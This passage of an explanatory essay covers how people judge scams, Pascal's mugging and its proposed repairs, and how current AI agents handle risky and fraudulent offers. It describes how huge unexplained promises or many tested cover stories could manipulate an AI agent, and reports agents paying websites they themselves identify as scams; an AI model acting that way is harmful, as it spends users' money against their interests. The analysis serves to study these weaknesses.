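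In the standard model, each offer gives her an impression of how suspicious it is. Scams seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some genuine offers look worse than some scams. She calls an offer a scam if the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of scams flagged) − z(share of genuine offers flagged)

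where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who flags 90% of scams and 20% of genuine offers has a sensitivity of 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. If she moves her threshold without getting any better at telling offers apart, the two shares change together:

| Threshold | Scams flagged | Genuine offers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 68% | 5% |
| Middling | 90% | 20% |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% |

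An experiment therefore has to include genuine messages as well as scams. The prize-letter studies used no genuine letters, so they can't distinguish good judgement from general distrust.

In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) repeated an earlier experiment on phishing. Participants checked a fictional office worker's inbox, which contained 19 phishing emails and 19 genuine ones. They judged whether each email was phishing, said what they would do with it, and rated their confidence. Across the original experiments and the repeat, the 250 participants judged correctly 67% of the time, but their average confidence was 85%. *Email fraud* reports a similar experiment in which average accuracy was 68% and no participant got everything right.

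Participants were too trusting of some emails and too suspicious of others, which a single average error would not show. For almost every genuine email, 60% to 90% of participants recognised it as genuine. For the phishing emails, the share who answered correctly ranged from 15% to 85%. When participants were 90% to 99% confident in their judgement of a phishing email, they wrongly called it genuine 44% of the time.

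It is less clear how well these tasks reflect behaviour outside the laboratory. Canfield and colleagues had data from their participants' own computers, and performance on the task did not predict who had malicious software.

People's errors also depend on how much an email looks like a scam. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) tested people on simulated workplace emails. Each additional feature associated with phishing reduced the odds that participants recognised a genuine email by about 32%, but increased the odds that they recognised a phishing email by about 46%. If 80% of people recognise an ordinary genuine email, these figures imply that about 65% would recognise one with two more suspicious features. Some people will mistake a real bank's message for a scam if it is urgent and contains a strange link.

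### The same suspicion in two inboxes

Whether a given level of suspicion is too high or too low depends on the base rate of scams. Suppose a filter, or a person's own judgement, flags 90% of scams and 20% of genuine offers. It screens 1,000 offers in an inbox where 95% are scams, and 1,000 in another where 5% are.

| | 95% scams | 5% scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 855 | 45 |
| Scams that pass | 95 | 5 |
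| Genuine offers flagged | 10 | 190 |
| Genuine offers that pass | 40 | 760 |

In the inbox full of scams, 135 offers pass the screen, and 95 of them (70%) are scams. In the other inbox, the screen flags 235 offers, and 190 of them (81%) are genuine.

If a person gains as much from a genuine offer as they lose to a scam, the break-even scam probability is 50%. The owner of the first inbox should then refuse even offers that pass the screen, and the owner of the second should accept even offers that it flags.

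Both owners could do better by moving the threshold. With the same ability to tell offers apart, the owner of the first inbox should flag about 99% of scams and 63% of genuine offers. The owner of the second should flag only about 37% of scams and fewer than 1% of genuine offers. She would miss most scams, but catching more would mean refusing too many genuine offers.

People catch a smaller share of scams when scams are rare. Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails in a simulated office job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The study had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Some of the effect may come from people sensibly requiring stronger evidence to call an email a scam when scams are rare, but people may also stop paying attention when they seldom find anything.

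Experiments in which half the emails are phishing may exaggerate how well people detect phishing in everyday life, where fewer than 1% of emails are phishing. Stating the rate may not be enough to change people's behaviour. In the original phishing experiment, telling participants how many of the emails were phishing made little difference to their performance.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

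Wrongly deleting a genuine email may waste a few minutes of its recipient's time, while clicking on a fraudulent link may empty her bank account. She can therefore be right to treat an email as a scam even if it is probably genuine. If a false alarm costs her $10 and a miss costs $1,000, her break-even scam probability is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

These costs make the screen useful in the inbox with few scams. The owner should refuse a flagged offer, which has a 19% chance of being a scam, and accept one that passes, which has a 0.7% chance. The 190 false alarms cost $1,900, but the 45 scams the screen catches would have cost $45,000. Someone who saw only that four in five flagged offers were genuine might wrongly conclude that the owner was too suspicious.

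The unequal costs justify a low threshold for refusing, but they don't make a scam more likely. Someone who raises her estimate from 5% to 50% to be safe will make the same decision about this email, since both figures are above the 1% threshold. But she may then refuse a different offer that she ought to accept. Suppose it would bring her $300 if genuine and cost her $1,000 if a scam, which gives a break-even probability of 23%. If the true probability is 5%, accepting is worth 0.95 × $300 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $235 on average, but she refuses because she believes the probability is 50%.

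A fixed rule can be better than a careful estimate when nearly all offers of a given kind are fraudulent. A person who throws away every letter announcing a prize saves time and loses almost nothing. Someone who applied the same rule to job offers would miss real jobs.

People seem to confuse how bad a scam would be with how likely it is. In the phishing experiments, participants who thought falling for an attack would be more serious were also more inclined to judge an email as phishing. They did better on the phishing emails and worse on the genuine ones. This is only a correlation, so their suspicion may have come from something else.

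People also struggle to account for the costs of the two errors. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, ran a laboratory experiment with 207 participants. Participants would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, but could pay $5 beforehand for protection against the loss. The researchers asked participants how much they would pay for a hint about the ball's colour, and varied how often the hint was wrong.

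Suppose that the chance of a black ball is 10%. To someone who is neutral about risk, a perfect hint is worth $1.50, because she pays $5 for protection one time in ten instead of losing $20 one time in ten. If the hint has the same error rates as the screen, its value falls to $0.45:

- False alarms reduce it by 0.9 × 0.2 × $5 = $0.90, because she pays for protection that she doesn't need.
- Misses reduce it by 0.1 × 0.1 × $15 = $0.15, because she loses $20 instead of paying $5.

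False alarms do six times as much damage in total here, even though each miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, because there are many more chances for a false alarm. When black balls were rare, participants did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of false alarms. They also paid too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. Ugarov and colleagues' best explanation is that people treat both kinds of error alike. If people treat fraud warnings the same way, they will put up with too many false alarms when fraud is rare.

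### What warnings change

A warning can help people tell scams from genuine offers or make them more suspicious of both. *Can You Spot a Scam?*, an online experiment in Kenya, tested common tips for recognising phone scams. With the tips, people correctly identified more of the scams but fewer of the genuine messages, and their ability to tell the two apart did not significantly improve.

Casey Canfield has made a similar point about training in which an organisation sends its staff fake phishing emails and teaches those who fall for them. She thinks it may not make people better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones, but probably makes them more cautious. Greater caution can still be worthwhile. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) estimated the costs and benefits of measures against phishing, and found a greater net benefit from changing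 response bias than from improving sensitivity.

Their conclusion depends on how much harm each error does and how common phishing is. Suppose a warning moves people from the middling threshold to the suspicious one, so they flag 98% of scams instead of 90%, and 50% of genuine offers instead of 20%. If 5% of 1,000 offers are scams, they catch about four more scams but refuse 285 more genuine offers. The warning then does more good than harm only if a miss is more than about 70 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 95% are scams, they catch 76 more scams and refuse only 15 more genuine offers, so the warning helps overall even if a miss is only a fifth as harmful as a false alarm.

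Advice to consumers often leaves out the harm of rejecting genuine offers. Wood recommends that people focus on the risk of an offer and not on its possible benefits. This works for prize letters, but someone who applied it to every offer would accept almost nothing. The Office of Fair Trading suggested a more useful question for people who receive an unsolicited offer: "How much could I lose here?" It draws attention to a loss that victims tend to underestimate, and people can ask it without believing that every stranger is lying.

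More time may improve people's judgement without making them more suspicious of everything. Klapatch and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jones and others in which participants were worse at telling real emails from fraudulent ones when they had only five minutes. Scam letters often set a deadline, and a person who ignores it has time to check whether the offer is genuine.

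## How huge promises exploit an expected-value maximiser, and the proposed repairs

Under the break-even rule, a large enough promise can outweigh any doubt short of certainty. If a stranger asks for $5 and promises $5 billion in return, a person who maximises expected value should pay unless she is more than 99.9999999% sure that he is lying. A larger promise costs a fraudster nothing, so he can keep raising the sum until she pays, unless her trust falls as the promise grows.

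Pascal's mugging is the extreme version of this problem. It is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In the mugging, the reward is enormous but finite.

### A threat and an offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, and the stranger's number is far larger than that.

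Yudkowsky chose such a number because some formal theories of belief assign higher starting probabilities to simpler hypotheses. They halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it. But a short description can specify a vast number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrated this with two promises. The first is to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. If the story behind the promise takes more than 332 bits to describe, its probability is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels out the size of the promise. The second is to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives. Cancelling that would require a description more than a googol bits long, but the mugger can tell the story in a few sentences.

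The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal trusts this promise much less, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

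The mugger now claims that he can use magic to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values every extra day equally, without limit. He puts the chance that the mugger has this power and would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). Paying therefore has an expected gain of

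10¹⁸/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

### How fast trust has to fall

Let c be the mugger's demand, V the value he promises, and q(V) the probability that he will keep a promise of that size. Paying costs c for certain and brings V with probability q(V). The victim should therefore pay if

q(V) × V > c.

This is the break-even rule in another form. The gain is V − c and the loss is c, so the break-even scam probability is 1 − c/V.

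Suppose the victim's trust in a promise of V dollars is q(V) = 1/√V. The promise then has an expected value of √V dollars, so a demand for $5 succeeds once V exceeds $25. If the victim is 1,000 times as suspicious, the mugger can still succeed by promising more than $25 million. But if q(V) = 1/V, the expected value is $1 however large the promise, and a demand for $5 never succeeds.

| Chance that the mugger pays | Worth of a $100 promise | Worth of a $10,000 promise | Worth of a $1 million promise | When a $5 demand succeeds |
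|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000, whatever he promises | $0.10 | $10 | $1,000 | Above $5,000 |
| 1/√V | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | Above $25 |
| 1/V | $1 | $1 | $1 | Never |
| 1/V² | $0.01 | $0.0001 | $0.000001 | Never |

Pascal is safe while the mugger offers money, because his trust in the mugger falls steeply as the sum grows. Pascal becomes vulnerable when he gives every possible promise the same probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports an objection by the philosopher Peter Baumann, who finds it implausible that the probability would not depend on the promise. The essay adds that if infinitely many possible promises each had the same nonzero chance of being true, the chances would add up to infinity.

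It is a mistake to add the chance that the mugger would pay 20 if he promised 20 to the chance that he would pay 30 if he promised 30. Both chances could be 100%, so they are not shares of one total. Pascal can coherently believe that there is a tiny chance of meeting someone who can and will grant anything.

Another form of Baumann's objection still holds, because the promise itself is evidence. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* points out that a mugger with real but limited powers would gain by exaggerating them, so a number that nobody can check is weak evidence of what he can do. How fast Pascal's trust should fall as the number grows depends on how often liars and honest magicians would name each number, which nobody knows.

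Another reply is that the possibilities cancel out. Perhaps the mugger will reward people who refuse, or kill his victims whether or not anyone pays. Yudkowsky answered that the probabilities would have to match exactly. If the threat is even slightly more likely to be true than its opposite, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else.

The problem also arises without a mugger. Suppose an agent considers a series of hypotheses with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, under which an action is worth 3, 9, 27 and so on. The hypotheses add 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on to the action's expected value. These amounts keep growing, so the sum never settles on a value. If an agent considers every describable hypothesis and has no limit to its utility, this can happen with every action, leaving the agent unable to compare them.

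### Whether people's trust falls fast enough

People also trust an offer less as it grows, partly because they suspect phantom costs. Someone who uses the risk–reward heuristic described earlier assumes that every offer is a fair bet, so she believes that q(V) = c/V. Her trust falls just fast enough to stop a larger promise from raising the offer's expected value. If it fell any more slowly, a large enough promise could exploit her.

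Prospect theory suggests that this may be too slow. With the 1992 values used earlier, a very small probability q gets a weight of roughly q^0.61, and a gain of V dollars has a value of V^0.88. If someone's trust is 1/V, the promise is worth about

V^−0.61 × V^0.88 = V^0.27

to her, which grows with V. Losing $5 has a value of about −9.3, so she pays once the promise passes about $4,000. To be safe at any size, her trust would have to fall at least as fast as 1/V^1.44. This calculation stretches the formula to much smaller probabilities than the original experiments used, and people may simply treat such probabilities as zero.

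The experiments on generous offers measured suspicion and willingness to accept, not probabilities, so they can't settle this question. People have other protection against huge promises, because extra money matters less to someone who is already rich and no stranger can pay more money than exists. Real prize scams promise thousands or millions of dollars rather than quadrillions, which suggests that a larger promise does not always attract more victims.

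Yudkowsky thought most people would laugh the mugger off, and wondered whether they have an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make. An artificial agent that follows a formula has no such instinct unless someone builds one in. Most proposed repairs are meant to replace the instinct with a rule that changes the utilities, the probabilities or the way the agent combines them.

### Limiting how much anything can be worth

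If no outcome can be worth more than some limit B, no promise can be worth more than q × B, where q is the judged probability that it will be kept. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an agent with a limit of 20 billion units. This agent should pay a mugger who asks for 20 units only if it thinks the chance that he will deliver is better than one in a billion. Pascal would have kept his wallet if his limit had been below 10 quadrillion happy days.

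It is hard to decide where to put the limit. A lifetime's possible pleasure, which might seem a natural choice, would change if the agent could live longer or feel more. It is even harder to choose a limit for someone who wants to reduce the suffering of all humanity, because the population may keep growing. An agent whose limit is too high remains open to mugging, while one whose limit is too low may reach it and have no reason to do anything more. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a hypothetical immortal agent that stops moving and starves because nothing can improve its situation.

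If utility approaches a limit but never reaches it, the agent is never completely indifferent to saving more lives. Suppose that saving x lives has a utility of x/(x + 1 million), which is always below 1. Saving 10 million lives for certain then has a utility of 0.909, while a 90% chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility below 0.9. The agent would therefore choose to save 10 million people for certain over a 90% chance of saving billions.

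This drawback is easier to accept for money than for lives. A person who already has a billion dollars may have little use for another billion, but a life in the second billion matters as much to the person living it as a life in the first.

### Penalising claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability instead. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, a randomly chosen member of the group has only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. This argument from the rarity of such influence gives the proportional fall in trust that defeats the mugger.

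*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates a drawback of the penalty. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for $5, and his target refuses because she starts with a probability of one in a googolplex that his claim is true. The mugger then tears open the sky and displays a giant image of himself. She still refuses, because she would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome such a low probability, far more than her senses can deliver. Even the chance that her brain cells have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is higher than one in a googolplex.

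Later, a colleague shows her a simple physical theory that fits all the telescope data. It implies that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people. She has to reject it, because it would give people alive today too much influence.

The penalty is less damaging when the numbers are merely astronomical. Yudkowsky very roughly estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. On his figures, the prior probability of being among the few people who could determine whether this happens is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and human eyes take in around a million bits per second. But a person has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim, and may get this wrong.

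*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Climate change may affect trillions of future people, so the penalty would put the starting chance that people today can do anything about it at about one in trillions. The argument for the penalty also depends on the size of the population, because in an infinite universe everyone could be in a position to affect a vast number of people.

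The penalty doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's version of the mugging. His mugger offers happy days to Pascal himself, so Pascal would not be one decision-maker among quadrillions of affected people. Hanson's argument would have to be based on days of life rather than people, and it is less obvious why a large number of days should make the promise less likely. Despite his own objections, Yudkowsky could not find a better starting point than combining this penalty with one for complexity.

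### Adjusting for unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general correction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a rough estimate should count for less than a reliable one, even if the rough one is equally likely to be too high or too low. He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more.

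The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66. If a restaurant site did the same, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose that experience suggests that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that a particular action has value X, and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of σ. Bayes' rule, which says how to combine earlier beliefs with new evidence, averages the two after weighting each by one over its variance:

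adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/σ²)/(1 + 1/σ²) = X/(1 + σ²).

Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's claim is as large as the claim, so σ = X. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), which falls as X rises above 1.

| Claimed value (X) | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

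The adjustment's effect depends on that assumption, as the first column of results shows. If the error does not grow with the claim, the mugger can still succeed by claiming more. If the error grows as the square root of the claim, the adjusted value levels off at 1. Larger claims become less valuable only if the error grows faster than that.

The size of the adjustment also depends on the bell curve, which gives an action worth 10 or more a starting probability below one in 10²³. This amounts to assuming that enormous opportunities almost never exist, and everyday experience is weak evidence for such a strong claim. If very valuable actions were rare but more common than the bell curve implies, the adjustment would reduce large claims by less.

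Karnofsky acknowledged that the starting distribution is hard to justify. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with charities in general, and nobody knows the true average for any of them. He was more confident in his objection to taking expected-value estimates literally than in this formula.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related point about real causes in *Pascal's scams* (2012). A risk-neutral person should be willing to spend nearly $1 million for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, but Szabo argued that outside lotteries, a low probability nearly always reflects poor evidence rather than known odds. He applied the term "Pascal's scams" to movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very unlikely outcomes with huge consequences, and he included people concerned about future AI. In the discussion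 that followed, defenders of one such group replied that it considered the danger quite probable, whereas a Pascal's mugging combines high stakes with a tiny probability.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

People can also misjudge q itself. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story to see whether allowing for such mistakes would protect Pascal. Suppose that half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half one in 10²⁰. Pascal always forms an opinion about which kind he has met, but he cannot tell them apart, so the true chance that his mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he thinks.

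Each mugger asks what Pascal believes, then promises enough happy days to make the offer look worth 1.5 of them, in exchange for a wallet worth one. If Pascal thinks the mugger is the more honest kind, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. That promise is really worth only about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he thinks the mugger is the less honest kind, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. That promise is really worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to pay, even though he trusts this mugger less.

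One answer is that Pascal should ignore an opinion he knows to be worthless. Russell replies that real judgements are usually somewhat informative, so Pascal should give them some weight and may get that weight wrong. If people tend to overestimate tiny probabilities, they should discount large promises further. Allowing for error in this way protects people from modest promises, but a mugger can overcome any fixed, finite discount by promising more.

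### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A more direct repair is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). With a cutoff of one in a trillion, Pascal would give the mugger nothing for a promise he thought less likely than that, however large the promised reward.

But someone who knows the cutoff can exploit it, as an example in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* shows. Suppose that a woman ignores probabilities of 5% or less, and a trader offers her a bet on a twenty-sided die. She wins a cent if it lands on any number from 1 to 19, and loses $1,000 if it lands on 20. She treats the 20 as impossible and accepts what looks like free money. The bet's actual expected value is

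0.95 × $0.01 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$49.99.

After 14 rolls, she is more likely than not to have lost at least $1,000. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help, because the trader can use a die with more sides.

She could protect herself by considering the rolls together. The chance of at least one 20 in 100 rolls is 99.4%, far above her cutoff. But she would then need to decide which risks to group. A driver who ignores a one-in-10-million risk of death on each trip sees no reason to wear a seat belt, although the risk over 50,000 trips is about 0.5%.

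How she divides up the outcomes also matters. If a lottery has 1,000 equally likely winners and her cutoff is 0.2%, she ignores every possible winner. The philosopher Nicholas Smith avoids this by letting the cutoff vary but never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome.

Smith and Monton both leave open how to choose the cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that very small probabilities break an assumption behind expected utility theory, but says that its own cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint, Razdan proposes that an AI agent should ignore anything less likely than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning. He argues that such a failure would always be a better explanation for any evidence that seemed to support a less likely hypothesis. He suggests that the chance of such a failure might be one in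 10 billion or lower for a well-designed system.

Coin flips show why this is too strong. Any particular sequence of 40 flips has a probability of about one in a trillion, yet a person who watches the flips can be confident of what she saw. A malfunction could have produced any of a trillion sequences, so it does not explain this one especially well. The proposal also doesn't protect an agent whose estimate is slightly above the cutoff. An agent that thinks a liar has a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth would still pay him if he promised enough.

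### Reckless, timid or intransitive

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that a better choice of repair would not remove all these difficulties, because every rule for choosing between such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or intransitive. Following a reckless rule means giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Following a timid rule means turning down a vastly better outcome because the chance of getting it is slightly lower. An intransitive rule violates the transitivity axiom.

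A chain of gambles shows why. Someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain can swap this for a 99% chance of saving 10,000, then for about a 98% chance of saving 100,000, and so on. Each swap multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99.

- If she refuses a swap and no larger number of lives would change her mind, she is timid, because she gives up an unlimited gain to avoid a small increase in risk.
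- If she accepts every swap and her preferences are transitive, she is reckless. After 2,300 swaps, she prefers a chance of about one in 10 billion to saving 1,000 people for certain.
- If she accepts every swap but still prefers the certain 1,000 lives to the final gamble, her preferences are intransitive.

Bounded utility is timid, as the earlier choice between saving 10 million lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving more showed. Ignoring small probabilities is also timid when a swap takes the probability below the cutoff. Expected value without a limit is reckless. Penalties on large claims don't avoid the result, but they can stop the agent from assigning the probabilities that cause the problem. An agent with strong evidence that the later gambles in the chain were genuine would still face the same choice.

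Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that people should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because the alternatives are worse. On this view, it would be strange if reducing a probability by 1% could outweigh any increase in the number of lives saved. Critics can reply that it is at least as strange to give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-10-billion chance of saving more. The theorem shows that we must reject one of these judgements, but not which one.

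Even a reckless agent need not pay the mugger. She should look for the best available chance of an enormous benefit, however tiny, and there may be better uses for her $5. But this only changes who gets her money. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magic powers and relies instead on research into humanity's long-term future and the risks of extinction.

### Lured by a lie or drained by trades

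Pascal's mugging differs from the money pump described earlier, in which a trader profits from someone's inconsistent preferences without having to lie. Pascal's preferences are consistent, and he would be very well off if the mugger were honest. He loses his wallet because he puts too much value on a false promise.

A mugger can still take all of his victim's money by returning repeatedly. If Pascal halves his trust each time the mugger fails to deliver, the mugger can double his promise each time so that the offer always looks equally good. Pascal keeps paying, although no single payment guarantees a loss.

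A mugger can also split one large demand into many small ones. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that trust should fall exactly in proportion to the promise, because if it fell faster, an agent could reject one large offer but accept the same offer in small pieces. However, proportional trust doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the probability that the mugger delivers V dollars is q(V) = 0.1/V, every promise of a dollar or more has an expected value of 10 cents. The agent refuses to pay $20 for a promise of $2,000, but will pay one cent for a promise of $1. After 2,000 of these small deals, it has paid $20 for promises totalling $2,000.

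The problem disappears if trust also depends on the price demanded. An agent that assumes every offer is worth 90% of its price, so that q = 0.9 × c/V, refuses both the large offer and the small ones. But it also refuses every genuine offer until it gets evidence that the other person is honest.

Money pumps are the basis of an influential argument about advanced AI, versions of which Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky have made. It has three steps:

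1. An agent that violates one of the axioms of expected utility is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. Developers and competition will make capable AI systems avoid such losses.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.

The first step fails for continuity, the axiom that an agent should accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at a better one. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates this axiom. Such an agent might pay a cent to avoid a risk of disaster, whether the risk is 1% or one in a trillion. This may be wasteful, but each payment removes a real risk, so the agent isn't certain to end up worse off.

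The second step is also doubtful, because an exploitable preference causes harm only if someone discovers it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Company boards that decide by majority vote, for example, can have circular preferences. If three directors rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Companies survive this, either because nobody takes advantage of it or because voting has other benefits.

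Removing every inconsistency would also take computing power and effort. Fraudsters usually exploit false beliefs rather than circular preferences, so a developer worried about fraud might do more good by teaching a system to recognise lies than by making its preferences perfectly consistent.

The conclusion also has little content on its own, because any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility under a suitable utility function. Suppose someone pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. She could be maximising her utility if she values a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, even though she ends up with an apple again and three cents less. To predict what an AI agent will do, we also need to know what it values.

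A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Where people often try to exploit an AI agent's inconsistencies, its developers have a reason to remove them, and the agent may come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser in those situations. But removing them would not protect it from lies. An agent immune to money pumps would still hand its wallet to the mugger if its utility had no limit and its trust in his promises fell too slowly as they grew.

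### Copying human suspicion into a machine

A developer might try to protect an AI agent by making it as suspicious as people are. The agent would then become warier as an unexplained promise grew, and could turn the mugger away even if the problems of unlimited utility remained unsolved. People also consider why a stranger would be so generous, which the scaling formula leaves out. This helps them distinguish an odd promise from a large but ordinary one, such as a salary.

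The machine would also refuse some genuine offers, as many households in Kenya did. In the earlier example of a $2,000 job that required a deposit, excessive suspicion cost $500 on average. One overly suspicious person loses little, but an equally suspicious system that handled a million such offers would cost its users $500 million.

Human suspicion is also easy to overcome. In the experiment with the recommended path, an unverified story about a game show made people much more willing to accept. A fraudster can easily invent such a story. If many copies of a system respond in the same way, he needs only one convincing story. He can also test thousands of versions on a machine, whereas a person would stop answering.

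Giving the machine human attitudes to probability could make matters worse. If it overweighted tiny chances, as people do in prospect theory, a promise of $4,000 might persuade it to hand over $5 even if its trust fell in proportion as the promise grew. If it rounded tiny chances down to zero, a trader could exploit it with the twenty-sided die.

Developers could copy only part of this. They could make the machine assign lower probabilities to larger unexplained promises, while leaving out people's distorted weights and their readiness to believe any stated reason. They could also make it consider repeated offers from the same source together, so that it would be harder to drain through small payments. But they would still have to decide how fast the probability should fall as promises grow. For ordinary job offers or discounts, they could estimate this from the share of offers of each size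 that turn out to be genuine. No such records exist for promises larger than anyone has ever kept, so developers would have to take the rate from a theory like Hanson's or Karnofsky's and accept its drawbacks.

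## How current AI agents handle risky and fraudulent offers

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or negotiating. They already spend people's money. For example, the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise agents to trade from dedicated accounts, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Like a person, an agent can misjudge how likely an offer is to be a scam, or weigh that probability badly against the payoffs. Experiments have also found that agents sometimes pay a website even though, if asked, they say it is a scam.

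### How language models choose between gambles

Whether a language model chooses by expected value depends on the model and how the gamble is worded. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices, based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, described the payoffs as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. They measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value.

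The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Changing the order of the options or the wording of the payoffs often changed the conversational models' choices, but it made little difference to the reasoning models.

The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Expected value predicted about 77% of majority choices in the much wider range of gambles described earlier, so the low correlation doesn't show that people generally ignore it.

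Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the difference between the two groups. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning made choices much closer to expected value. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect. Most of them came closest to expected value when they gave a one-sentence reason.

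In another version, the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. The choices of all the leading models moved away from expected value, and those of the conversational models moved much further. This matters for online shopping because an agent may see reviews and earlier orders but not a stated probability of fraud.

Marks and Vollberg tested nine models on choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, with up to £12 at stake. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Others were less consistent, such as GPT-4o mini, which took the gamble 54% of the time when its expected value was lower.

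When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure amount. Prospect theory, which captures this caution, fitted best for eight of the nine models. But the models showed little loss aversion. They weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people was 2.25 times. Because every gamble had even odds, the experiment can't show how these models treat the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

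An agent that follows expected value may take risks that its user would refuse. Suppose an offer brings $1,000 if genuine and costs $1,000 if fraudulent, and the chance of a scam is 40%. Accepting gains $200 on average, so the agent accepts. But a user who counts losses double values the offer at 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $2,000 = −$200. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) changed a small model's attitude to risk by altering its internal activity. Developers may be able to do the same with agents, but they would still have to find out how much risk each user would accept.

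### Rebuilt scam websites

In these experiments, the models didn't have to judge whether anyone was lying. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment by rebuilding 363 scam websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. The sites were in 26 languages and included fake shops, rental listings, investment platforms and job offers. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. They hosted all the sites themselves, so no real money changed hands.

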